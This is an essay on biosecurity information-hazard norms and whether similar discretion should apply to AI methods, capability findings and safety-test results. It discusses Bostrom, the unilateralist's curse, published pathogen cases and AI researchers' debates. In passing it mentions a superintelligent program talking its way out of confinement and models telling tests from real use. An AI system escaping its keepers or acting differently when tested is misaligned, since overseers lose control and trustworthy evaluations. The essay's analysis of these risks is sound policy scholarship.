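# Biosecurity information-hazard norms as a model for discretion about AI capabilities

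## What an information hazard is and what the biosecurity norm asks

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and preparing for dangerous disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Some people in the field belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They focus on the worst outbreaks and generally avoid publicly discussing specific ways to carry out a biological attack. They will talk about masks, vaccines, treaties and the weapons programmes of the last century, but they may well not answer a newcomer who asks exactly which attack worries them.

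Their usual reason is that such talk is an information hazard (or "infohazard"), a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The term has since come into use in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some people think researchers should be similarly discreet about what AI systems can do and how to build better ones. The biosecurity norm's founding texts recommend less secrecy than people tend to assume.

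### Bostrom's typology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, however damaging. It covers both film spoilers and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, so calling something an information hazard doesn't establish how harmful it would be to publish.

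Most of the paper lists kinds of information hazard, only a handful of which appear in the later debate. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom's example is the idea of getting a bomb out of nuclear fission, from which a well-prepared developer could work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough help. An attention hazard is the risk of drawing notice to a dangerous idea or fact that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and people who debate their own worst vulnerabilities shorten that search. The fact that anyone can look something up therefore does not fully justify repeating it. But Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression also draws attention, since an adversary who notices somebody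 hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

A template hazard comes from offering a model to copy. Bostrom's examples are bad role models and an organisation's working processes, which a rival can imitate. Development hazard is a much larger category. Progress in a whole field of knowledge gives people new capabilities, and these have bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. The main example is physics before the atomic bomb, including the basic research that laid the foundations for it. Bostrom also counts medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, because population growth has its own risks, but he explicitly says that a risk of this kind does not show that anyone ought to hold a field back.

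By "artificial intelligence hazard" Bostrom means a threat that comes mainly from a program's own cognitive sophistication, rather than from any machinery it controls at the outset. For instance, a superintelligent program that could only exchange text with its keepers might talk its way out of confinement. The entry covers danger from AI systems rather than from discussion of them, so it is a mistake to cite it as Bostrom's warning against publishing AI research. Knowledge about AI falls under development hazards, as does knowledge about any risky technology. The paper's summary table lists the artificial intelligence hazard next to failures and misuse of computer networks, but in the text Bostrom declines to count it as an "information system hazard", except in special cases such as a virus in an AI's operating system.

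Bostrom does not argue for secrecy either. He catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. Although he leaves policy outside the paper's scope, his remarks on it lean towards openness, if anything. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because even after counting the hazards, a society may still invest too little in finding things out and spreading them. Where a response is needed, it might be to do less research of a certain kind or, if the harm comes from people knowing only part of the story, to tell them the rest. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power rests on access to secrets.

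The paper ends by describing two possible attitudes without choosing between them. One is to think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or actively impede, and to involve outsiders because scholars favour their own fields. The other is to stay loyal to free inquiry and accept that it will sometimes do harm. Bostrom observes that perhaps the strongest reason for the second is itself an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness.

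### The unilateralist's curse

A norm of silence therefore needs a justification beyond the typology. Part of that justification is probabilistic. Suppose ten scientists know of the same finding, all of them mean well, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, and publishes if they do, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 40%. It rises to 64% with twenty scientists and 92% with fifty.

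Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the problem its name. In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of some initiative, whose true value is *V\**. Each estimate equals *V\** plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution function *F*. If *V\** is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks it positive is

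*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In the model, nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism, but the group still acts too often because the highest estimate, not the average, determines whether someone acts. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, the probability *P* that at least one person in a group of four acts is about one half.

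The 40% in the example is correct only if the colleagues' errors are independent. Colleagues who have read the same papers and talked to the same people tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong but raises the chance that all of them are.

As a remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". A person who acts for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the group's surplus of initiatives could be expected to disappear. They describe three ways of getting there:

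- The people concerned can pool their data and reasoning before anybody acts. With a hazardous finding this may be no help, since sharing the information can be the very step in dispute.
- Each can correct her own estimate by asking what the initiative is probably worth given that she is the most optimistic person in the group, much as a prudent bidder at an auction bids below her own valuation. In one version of the model, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1.
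- Each can keep her opinion and defer in what she does. She might follow existing laws or customs, call a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how that vote would go and abide by it.

If the ten scientists in the example vote, the chance that six or more err at once is about three in a million, again assuming independence. Even letting the tallest person decide, a rule the paper discusses as a test case, would reduce the risk from 40% to 5%. Real groups have done something similar. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until they settled guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

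The paper contains a serious objection to its own principle. Much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have outvoted, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. The paper replies that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may once have held people back so much that the curse did some good by counteracting them. That is reasonable, but it makes the principle conditional, because more conformity makes matters worse in a group that is already too timid. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on this historical concession. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people in informal discussion treat the curse as a flaw in any group, however rational its members.

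The curse also has a less discussed opposite. When any one member can block an initiative, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides and too few initiatives go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally equivalent. By the same reasoning, a group can be expected to lose too many useful conversations if one worried participant can end a conversation by calling its subject an infohazard.

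### What the guidance asks people to do

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* to explain the norm to reading groups and people entering the field. A course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact uses a version last updated in May 2024. Bakerlee and Alexanian state that the document "does not constitute an official policy", call it a work in progress and expect it to change.

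Someone who wants to discuss a biological threat should first see whether a well-known historical case will do, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons programme. If not, a "black box" may work, meaning an imaginary virus with alarming properties and no speculation about the biology behind them. The guidance also lists subjects that seem safe. For example, one may mention that some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders poorly, but a list of those companies would be a hazard. One may also discuss how much a user can learn from language models about classic biological weapons, including the published methods for measuring this, but information about the models' ability to come up with novel weapons could be hazardous. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask groups not to brainstorm new ways to do harm with biology, even to find weaknesses. They would rather see people work on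 defences that help against many threats at once, because such work depends little on the details of any one threat.

Before taking a larger step, such as publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon, people should consult others, ideally senior members of the biosecurity community. The slogan "Be an agent, not a unilateralist" refers to the unilateralist's curse. Even if twenty-four people think of a hazard and keep it to themselves, a twenty-fifth can spread it irreversibly. The guidance names people to contact and asks that messages leave out sensitive details. If a conversation moves toward dangerous information, anybody may interrupt, suggest a historical example instead, or change the subject without saying why, because an explanation could draw attention to the hazard. Sometimes it is better to raise the matter privately afterwards, or not to raise it at all.

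One reason for this caution is an attention hazard that seems to have come true. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote to an associate that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Bakerlee and Alexanian also offer a calculation, which they call contrived. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over thirty years and would become widely known in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would mean thirty years of exposure instead of twenty, which they say could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That figure looks like a mistake. If the design accounts for 5% of the risk, 50% more exposure would increase the total by 2.5% of itself, so a total risk of 10% would become 10.25%. A delay of some years still has value, but much less than their figure suggests.

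They answer the complaint that the norm is awful for clear thinking with "Agreed, it's awful", and they grant that caution makes coordination harder and leaves newcomers uninformed. They also accept that targeted disclosure, telling only those who can reduce a danger, is sometimes right, though reading groups should seldom do it.

### Bad actors, careless actors and the risks of secrecy

In *Bioinfohazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wanted principles that people could apply without taking somebody's word for it. They sort hazards into four categories by what might get out (a conceptual idea or the details of implementation) and whom it might reach (a bad actor or a careless one). Including the careless actor is useful because talk of infohazards usually focuses on terrorists. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the authorities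 had refused to approve it for pest control. Farmers, who need not have wished any person harm, are believed to have smuggled it in. Two further risks apply to all four categories. Harmless information can become dangerous as technology gets cheaper, and a poor first presentation of a real risk can lead people to dismiss a better one later.

The other half of the post concerns the risks of secrecy, which in the authors' experience effective altruists tend to overlook:

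- Defenders make less progress, because they cannot build on one another's ideas.
- Dangerous work carries on because no outsider hears of it. In 1972 a graduate student's remark about an experiment her laboratory was considering led another scientist to warn her supervisor of dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.
- Workers who each see one step of a process may not realise what they are jointly making.
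- Talented people and funders pass over a field that looks empty from outside.
- Attempts at suppression spread the information further (the "Streisand effect").

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher whose arguments for caution have shaped the norm, broadly agreed in the comments about which areas were riskier, but disagreed about why people stay quiet. He wrote that the main motive for discretion is often, "perhaps usually", something other than infohazards: the subject is politically delicate, experts have worked on it for decades, and clumsy newcomers can alienate the people whose support they need. One of the authors replied that conversations about disease still kept getting shut down, and that many people seemed to understand the infohazard "meme" better than the subject itself. Both can be right, in which case some of the silence attributed to hazard control in the field is ordinary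 professional tact and has to be justified on other grounds.

### Disagreement about where the line runs

No authority enforces the norm, and people who follow it draw the line in different places. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, deny that there are "bright lines" between safe and hazardous information, since the danger depends partly on who might use it. Mir-Montazeri (2023), in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, reported that even senior professionals apply different thresholds. In practice, she wrote, junior people deferred to the staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, who were especially cautious and had little time to explain themselves. Alexanian replied that some people she respected would think the guidance encouraged too much deference and secrecy, while others would think that so much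 talk of caution was itself an attention hazard.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours found an equally wide range of views when it interviewed established biosecurity experts, only some of them effective altruists, for *Anonymous answers*. One expert would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and thought that broad categories and framings also required care. Another thought that excessive care currently did much more damage than carelessness, and that a few people had gained great influence by invoking hazards that nobody else could examine. A third admitted to having no really disciplined way of dealing with the question.

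Some researchers have tried to replace this private judgement with a procedure. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions lack clear guidance they can act on. Under their scheme, written for a research centre at the think tank RAND, staff score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. The scores place a project in one of four classes, from no risk to critical risk, and an independent body reviews the judgement. A project with a high score may be published without its methods or data or, in rare cases, stopped. Atanda and colleagues hope that other institutions will adapt the scheme, but it needs managers and reviewers, which a reading group or a lone blogger does not have.

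## The case for silence about biological attack, and the objections

In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should discuss strategy openly and withhold only technical detail. Gregory Lewis disagreed in a long comment. Both accepted that some information should stay private, but they differed over how much a general discussion of threats reveals and who gains from it.

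### Strategy and technical detail

Turchin reduced the decision to a formula. The value of a public statement about a risk is

*V* = Δ*I* − Δ*IH*

where Δ*I* is the gain in humanity's chance of survival from being better prepared, and Δ*IH* is the added chance of catastrophe because bad actors will know about the risk too. If people count only the second term, they can object to almost anything, since even news of a better defence may help somebody get round it.

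Turchin expected that sharing general ideas would help defenders more than attackers. A defender needs a full list of dangers, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one, and in biology much of that knowledge is already in print. He also doubted that amateurs could make matters much worse. An idea that comes to an outsider in a day is probably obvious to specialists, and someone who cares less about prevention may well publish it soon anyway. He advised anyone with a worrying idea to search for it online and then ask one respected scientist in private.

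Lewis accepted the principle of weighing benefits against harms, but disputed most of the estimates. A typical terrorist "is no mastermind", so an idea that experts find obvious may be new to an attacker, who could learn from others what he would never have thought of himself. Lewis therefore judged novelty by what a relatively uninformed bad actor knows, and by that standard it is risky even to highlight something buried in the scientific literature. He emphatically rejected the idea that so much is already public that further disclosure can't make things worse. He also thought delay was usually worthwhile even if somebody else would eventually publish, except in the rare case where one knows that publication is imminent. Bakerlee and Alexanian make the same point with Darwin, who worked out natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did.

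Lewis also denied that general ideas are safe. Sometimes it is harder to see that something could be misused than to misuse it. Most of the danger is then in the idea, which Turchin's rule would allow people to share. Even remarking that nobody discusses an area may prompt people to look into it. This is a good objection, but its strength depends on how often the insight is the hard part. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought the practical work was much harder than people imagine, because virologists need decades of training to handle a single family of viruses.

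### Telling only those who can act

Lewis's most important argument concerns the option of telling only a few people, which the formula leaves out. Turchin compared publishing only with silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a public warning would bring 10 units of better preparation and 6 units of help to attackers. Its net benefit would be 4, so it would be better than silence. If a private warning would bring 8 units of preparation and only 1 unit of help to attackers, its net benefit would be 7, and it would be the better choice. But if it reached the wrong people and brought only 3 units of preparation, with the same help to attackers, its net benefit would be 2, and publishing would be better.

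Lewis expected targeted disclosure to capture most of the benefit because the people who can reduce a given biological risk are usually few and known: particular academics, parts of government, some of civil society. A scientist may need to know that their work could be misused, but other readers of the journal that published it gain little from knowing. General information is enough for most people deciding which causes to fund, and the few who allocate large sums can hear more in private. He also thought that public discussion could itself do harm, for instance by alarming people or souring relations with scientists.

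His other main argument was that disclosure cannot be undone, whereas a secret can always be revealed later. That is a reason to wait when people are unsure. Another is the unilateralist's curse, which *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) had raised about the making of an extinct relative of smallpox. A commenter answered that silence can be irreversible too. If someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to build in better protection early on, the commenter argued, the world would not now depend on so much insecure code. The commenter could not think of a biological equivalent, but one might be laboratory equipment that spreads before anyone has built safeguards into it.

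Both men appealed to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker first. Turchin emphasised that they publish if the maker does not respond, while Lewis emphasised the private warning and noted that a biological weakness may be far harder to fix than a software flaw. He thought security services were a closer model than universities, since much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse.

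### Three published cases

Lewis and colleagues developed the argument for scientists in the same year. They ask researchers to predict which work will produce hazardous information before they do it, to consider how much that information would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They illustrate the second step by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. They advise caution under uncertainty because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable.

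Their first case is from 2001, when Australian researchers working on mouse control published an unexpected result with mousepox that raised doubts about relying on vaccines alone against a deliberate release of smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise repeat the experiment without realising what it could produce. Some critics thought the result helped only attackers. Other critics, at the researchers' own institution, thought the result was predictable and the experiment therefore unnecessary. Some experts were grateful because the paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues do not say who was right, but because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation, they would want stronger reasons to publish than if less were at stake.

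The second case began in 2011, when two laboratories produced papers on how H5N1 bird flu could come to spread between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing them in full, and influenza researchers paused work of this kind. Governments eventually let most of it resume, with new checks on proposals before funding. The disease had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003 (the paper gives this as 58%, but it is 53%), and people who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for. Withholding that information would hinder an attacker, but it would also make the natural virus harder to monitor.

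The third case is the most useful for judging the norm, because other scientists later found out whether the fear was justified. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence seems responsible, but it meant that very few groups could study the toxin or work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism that produces it, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. Their reassessment appeared in print in 2016.

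So the reason for secrecy was a mistake, and secrecy made the mistake harder to find. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm, especially since they see the toxin as a possible terror weapon rather than a global threat. Giving strains to other laboratories, a form of targeted disclosure, led to the correction. The case is therefore strong evidence against withholding information about a hazard from competent peers, but much weaker evidence for putting the sequence online.

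### Whether warnings inspire attackers

Lewis and colleagues also give two examples of public concern prompting a weapons programme. When states repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, then developed and used its own. Al-Qaeda became interested in them after American warnings. Atanda and colleagues add that the group then relied on published biomedical research, although the large attack it hoped for never took place.

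In both cases a general idea spread first, which is the kind of information Turchin would have left open. But two cases cannot establish how often this happens, because nobody counts the warnings that had no such effect. The Japanese example is also awkward for advocates of silence, because a treaty against a weapon has to name it.

The experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours drew different conclusions. One worried particularly about attention hazards, and pointed out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert wanted the field to recruit more specialists but never to become a "populous movement". Another thought that most of the inspiration comes from exciting stories about killing a billion people from a garage, and that a truthful account would put people off, because the work takes years, costs a fortune and probably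 ends in arrest.

Al-Qaeda's records give the second expert some support. In a message quoted by Bakerlee and Alexanian, al-Zawahiri described the enemy's concern that such weapons "can be produced simply". This supposed ease was part of the attraction. Warnings that emphasised the difficulty might have done less harm, though they would also have been less useful for raising money for defence.

### People who need to know

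Lewis's case for targeted disclosure assumes that people who hold dangerous information know whom to tell, and then tell them. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours described a case in which the right people are not fully told. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have staff who judge whether an order could contribute to a weapon. When these screeners ask the government which sequences are dangerous, it identifies some and withholds others as information hazards. A customer may therefore order a sequence that officials consider harmful, and the screener would have no means of recognising it. The expert called this "probably the number one argument against information hazards". By Lewis's standard it is a mistake, since screeners should be among the first to be told. A cautious institution can easily make this mistake, because nobody outside can see what it has withheld.

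Sometimes nobody can identify the people who should be told. Another expert had met many young researchers outside effective altruism who feared that others might misuse their work and did not know that anyone was working on the problem. A third favoured publicising the horsepox synthesis because the remedies needed political action, and governments do not act on dangers they have not heard of.

Secrecy also creates problems for newcomers to the field. In *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, Mir-Montazeri quotes a researcher who complains of a "gospel" of approved projects. People kept asking the researcher whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. A commenter said they had chosen ultraviolet light partly to avoid secrets, and wondered whether more sensitive work would have done more good.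 Secret work is also hard to show to employers, which matters most to people who don't yet have a reputation.

Mir-Montazeri is most persuasive on policy advice. She considers a proposal to stockpile powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion before storage. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year. To justify that cost, an advocate has to explain why ordinary masks would not be enough, and the explanation involves pathogens that the norm discourages people from describing. One of her mentors said that advice with hidden reasons was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. The evidence for a backlash is thin. When a reader asked for examples, Alexanian offered several articles but classed them as suspicion or criticism, and the reader replied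 that the most relevant one seemed to be about how likely extreme attacks are. Still, an official would understandably hesitate to spend $8 billion a year without being told why.

### Threats that outsiders cannot check

An expert made a more personal version of this complaint to 80,000 Hours, saying that some people had gained power through secrecy. The expert liked most of these people but thought they made too many errors, on subjects where the expert could judge their reasoning, to deserve that kind of trust on other subjects. The expert suspected that their ideas about the main threats probably contained severe mistakes, which others could not point out because they did not know what the ideas were. The expert still kept the secrets, to be cooperative, but found most of them unimpressive.

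The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that, by 2100, engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. David Thorstad, another philosopher, says in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that effective altruists were reluctant to tell him exactly what the threat was supposed to be, so he collected experts' reasons for doubting such figures and asked whether Ord's published arguments overcome them. He thinks they do not. Ord describes laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology, but sceptics accept most of these facts too, and Thorstad finds little argument leading from them to 1 in 30. By comparison, a long report for the US government on the risks of enhancing pathogens modelled at most 80 million deaths.

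One reply is that Ord's estimate covers the technology of the 2080s as well as today's, so present evidence can't refute it. Another is that there have been only three surveys of experts on the question, two with biased methods and one with a small sample, according to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*. If that is right, neither Thorstad nor his opponents can settle the matter by appealing to expert opinion.

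An outsider can learn very little from a refusal to explain, because people with a strong secret argument would decline to give it, and so might people with a weak one. Their response to an offer of private review is more informative, since people with a strong argument have less to fear from it. Thorstad says he suggested that a government health agency or the CIA independently evaluate the concerns, and that the people he approached refused. They may have had good reasons, and only his account is public. But a confidential review by a competent agency looks very much like the targeted disclosure that Lewis recommends, and people who decline it can't expect others to accept a figure like 1 in 30 on trust.

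Bakerlee and Alexanian say that, in their experience, people can mostly decide what to work on from historical weapons programmes and published research, without details of speculative threats. That seems right for someone choosing between work on vaccines and work on air filters. It is less convincing for effective altruists who rank biological threats against other dangers by the probability of extinction, because no attack in the published history came close to causing extinction.

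### Other reasons and written rules

Commenters on Mir-Montazeri's post suggested that people giving policy advice use the least hazardous argument that supports the policy. Natural pandemics are enough to justify most measures for responding to an outbreak, and laboratory accidents are enough to justify many measures for preventing one. Only a few proposals depend on the risk of deliberate attack. When Mir-Montazeri asked about her own example, the answer was that natural outbreaks justify stocks of basic equipment and that accidents probably justify the better respirators.

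This works well for deciding whether to do something, but less well for deciding how much. The risk of another influenza pandemic is a good reason to store masks, but the case for a stockpile costing $40 billion may depend on expecting something much worse. An advocate who privately worries about engineered weapons and talks only about influenza may win the vote, but she hasn't addressed the complaint that effective altruists hide their reasons. She could at least say that she has further concerns and that the public case stands without them.

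The other remedy is to write the rules down. Mir-Montazeri proposed a fuller manual, a hotline for newcomers and a closed forum. Atanda and colleagues' scheme for RAND goes further. Researchers complete a ten-question form when they propose a project and a sixteen-question form within its first eight weeks, then repeat both before publication. The first form takes under half an hour and the second about an hour. Researchers have to describe possible misuse and the benefits that would be lost by restricting the work. The scheme's options include publishing only part of the work, stopping the project, and sharing results only with those who need them.

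A procedure like this improves on private judgement because it makes people give someone their reasons. It would not necessarily have prevented the botulinum error, since those researchers did leave out the sensitive data when they published. The scoring is also weakest for unlikely catastrophes, where the norm matters most. Atanda and colleagues warn that their grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of the same disaster in one box, although the second is a hundred times worse in expectation, and they advise separate calculations for such cases. Outside experts may sit on the review board, but the research centre's leaders convene it and make the final decision. The scheme encourages institutions to consider publishing anonymised cases or statistics about their reviews. Outsiders could then see how often institutions choose secrecy, but could not tell whether those choices were right.

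## Should people hold back what they know about AI capabilities?

A request for discretion about "AI capabilities" can cover three kinds of knowledge. Method information is knowledge of how to build more capable AI systems, such as a faster way to train them. Capability findings are knowledge of what existing systems can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests. Misuse instructions are knowledge of how to use an AI system to cause a particular harm. A company can announce that its model does a week of a programmer's work without revealing how it trained the model or how a criminal might use it. A good reason to withhold one kind of information may therefore not apply to the others.

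The biosecurity model entered the discussion because of concerns about misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that machine learning researchers published much of their work openly, often including source code, and asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons. As a model for discussing this, it pointed to biologists' debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to understand certain threats. It called for a similar debate rather than a rule of silence. It also asked anyone who adopted restrictions to give their reasons publicly, and warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

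Most later advocates of discretion have worried about a different danger. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and many fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before anyone knows how to align it. If they are right, a discovery that speeds up AI is dangerous even when everyone who reads about it is law-abiding.

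### The case for keeping methods quiet

Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, asked alignment researchers to agree on what to publish, since their work sometimes produces results that would help anyone build stronger AI. Kosoy thought most results should be published as long as no single group is likely to reach safe AGI alone, because progress is then a joint effort. Secrecy becomes more attractive near the end, when one group might get there by itself. In the comments, Kosoy suggested judging a result by how much it supplies something AI still lacks, how close it is to a practical method and how original it is. But Kosoy pointed out that a list of what AI still lacks might itself be an infohazard.

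A commenter proposed a simpler test. Suppose that safety and capability are both quantities, and that the future depends on which reaches its threshold first. If a result adds *s* to safety and *c* to capability, and all other future research will add *S* and *C*, publishing it helps when

*s*/*c* > *S*/*C*.

Suppose the world's research adds one unit of safety for every ten of capability. A result that adds one unit of safety for every five passes because it beats that average. Kosoy objected that this standard is too lenient if the world is heading for failure, because a result that barely beats a bad average still reduces the time in which luck might improve the outcome.

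Another commenter objected to the whole project, arguing that it would be unwise for the AI safety community to decide what to withhold from the public without the wider field, whose work is a large part of the subject. Kosoy answered that the guidelines were for alignment researchers' own results, which they should withhold from the wider AI community even more than from the public. A group doesn't need permission to keep its own results private. But if most of the danger comes from the wider field, a small community's private guidelines don't address most of it, and a norm for everybody would need the consent of the people Kosoy wanted to leave out.

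The alignment company Conjecture, founded in March 2022, wrote such guidelines for itself. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) allows staff to share secret projects only with listed individuals, private projects only with certain groups, and public projects with anyone. The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as code, techniques and theories that make training faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a published technique of this kind, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

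Conjecture justified the tiers by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. So people hear about a project only if they need to. An "infohazard coordinator", at first the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows every secret and rules on disputes. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including a senior manager, loses their job.

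Under these rules it is much easier to make something secret than to release it. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator normally agrees. Moving the project from secret to private requires the consent of everyone who knows the secret. Making it public requires the consent of all the project's members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If ten people know a harmless secret and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to its release, the chance that at least one objects is about 40%. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, and it is acceptable only if leaks are much worse than lost research.

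Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies. According to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), many people and organisations expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to such a policy and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Releases of more capable systems continued "with no signs of slowing down". One small company's discretion had no visible effect on the pace of the field, though that doesn't show that the information it withheld was harmless.

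In 2024 Tamsin Leake, another advocate of secrecy, went much further and asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI, with few exceptions. Leake reasoned that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that alignment is the harder task, so a discovery useful to both groups mostly helps the larger one. Leake also argued that repeating an idea that is already public can be harmful because it can bring the idea to more people's attention, and that readers can infer an idea is powerful even from someone calling it frightening. When asked where researchers should share their work privately, Leake said no infrastructure for this existed and suggested they keep it to themselves.

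Several alignment researchers disagreed in the comments. One argued that high-level ideas are worth little because the field has so many of them, and that the value lies in knowing which ones work. Another assumed that at least ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that the two groups are equally able. On those assumptions, if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by 10% at most. If they stopped publishing and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50%.

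This is a strong reply, but it depends on safety researchers' discoveries being no more useful to developers than anybody else's. A commenter countered that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers, had helped OpenAI turn "weird text predictors" into a very useful product. The person who did the arithmetic doubted that such cases were typical. Leake later described the post as an attempt to make people weigh the decision to publish, and thought that research into which goals to give an AI was mostly fine to share, which is much closer to Kosoy's position than to silence.

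### The case for sharing capability findings

All of this mainly concerns method information, although Leake's plea, taken literally, would also cover capability findings. Paul Christiano defended publishing capability findings in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped start ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI systems could do dangerous things, and he wanted it to share more. He was thinking especially of language model agents, which pursue a goal by having a language model take one step after another.

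Christiano argued that developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions. They may guard it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that it cannot tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond to dangerous capabilities once they knew about them. He thought better understanding of capabilities could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent". Publication would also speed up AI by attracting investment and showing researchers what to fix, but he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the risk added by this acceleration.

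He thought the downside of publishing was small partly because the people driving progress already know their systems well, so published findings mostly inform outsiders. This weakens his first argument, because if developers already know what their systems can do, publication will do little to correct their precautions, and most of the benefit has to come from governments and other outsiders. He could reply that the engineers who know a system well are often not the managers who decide how to guard it.

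Christiano agreed that a small group should not act alone against the consensus on a risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and said he would become more sceptical if a relevant community opposed it. This is close to the imaginary vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, except that the result depends on who votes.

Besides capability findings, he would have shared small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from test results. Some other borderline material could be misused more easily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Full test transcripts can also contain hazardous details, which *Expanding External Access To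 Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting.

Redaction raises the problem of who decides what to remove. One developer has promised to publish its models' capabilities and relevant test results while taking care to minimise information hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the promise a fairly good mark but called for the developer to set its redaction criteria in advance, so that it could not just use its discretion. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a company removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

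### One day now against half a day later

Christiano also argued that speeding up some AI progress might do no harm. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. If agents mattered a great deal, this neglect left an "overhang" of easy improvements that companies would quickly make once they became interested. Making those improvements early would bring powerful AI closer at first but leave less room for sudden progress later.

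Count a day of preparation now as one unit. If faster progress costs one day now and gives back a fraction *r* of a day later, and each later day is worth *m* times as much, the net effect is

*mr* − 1.

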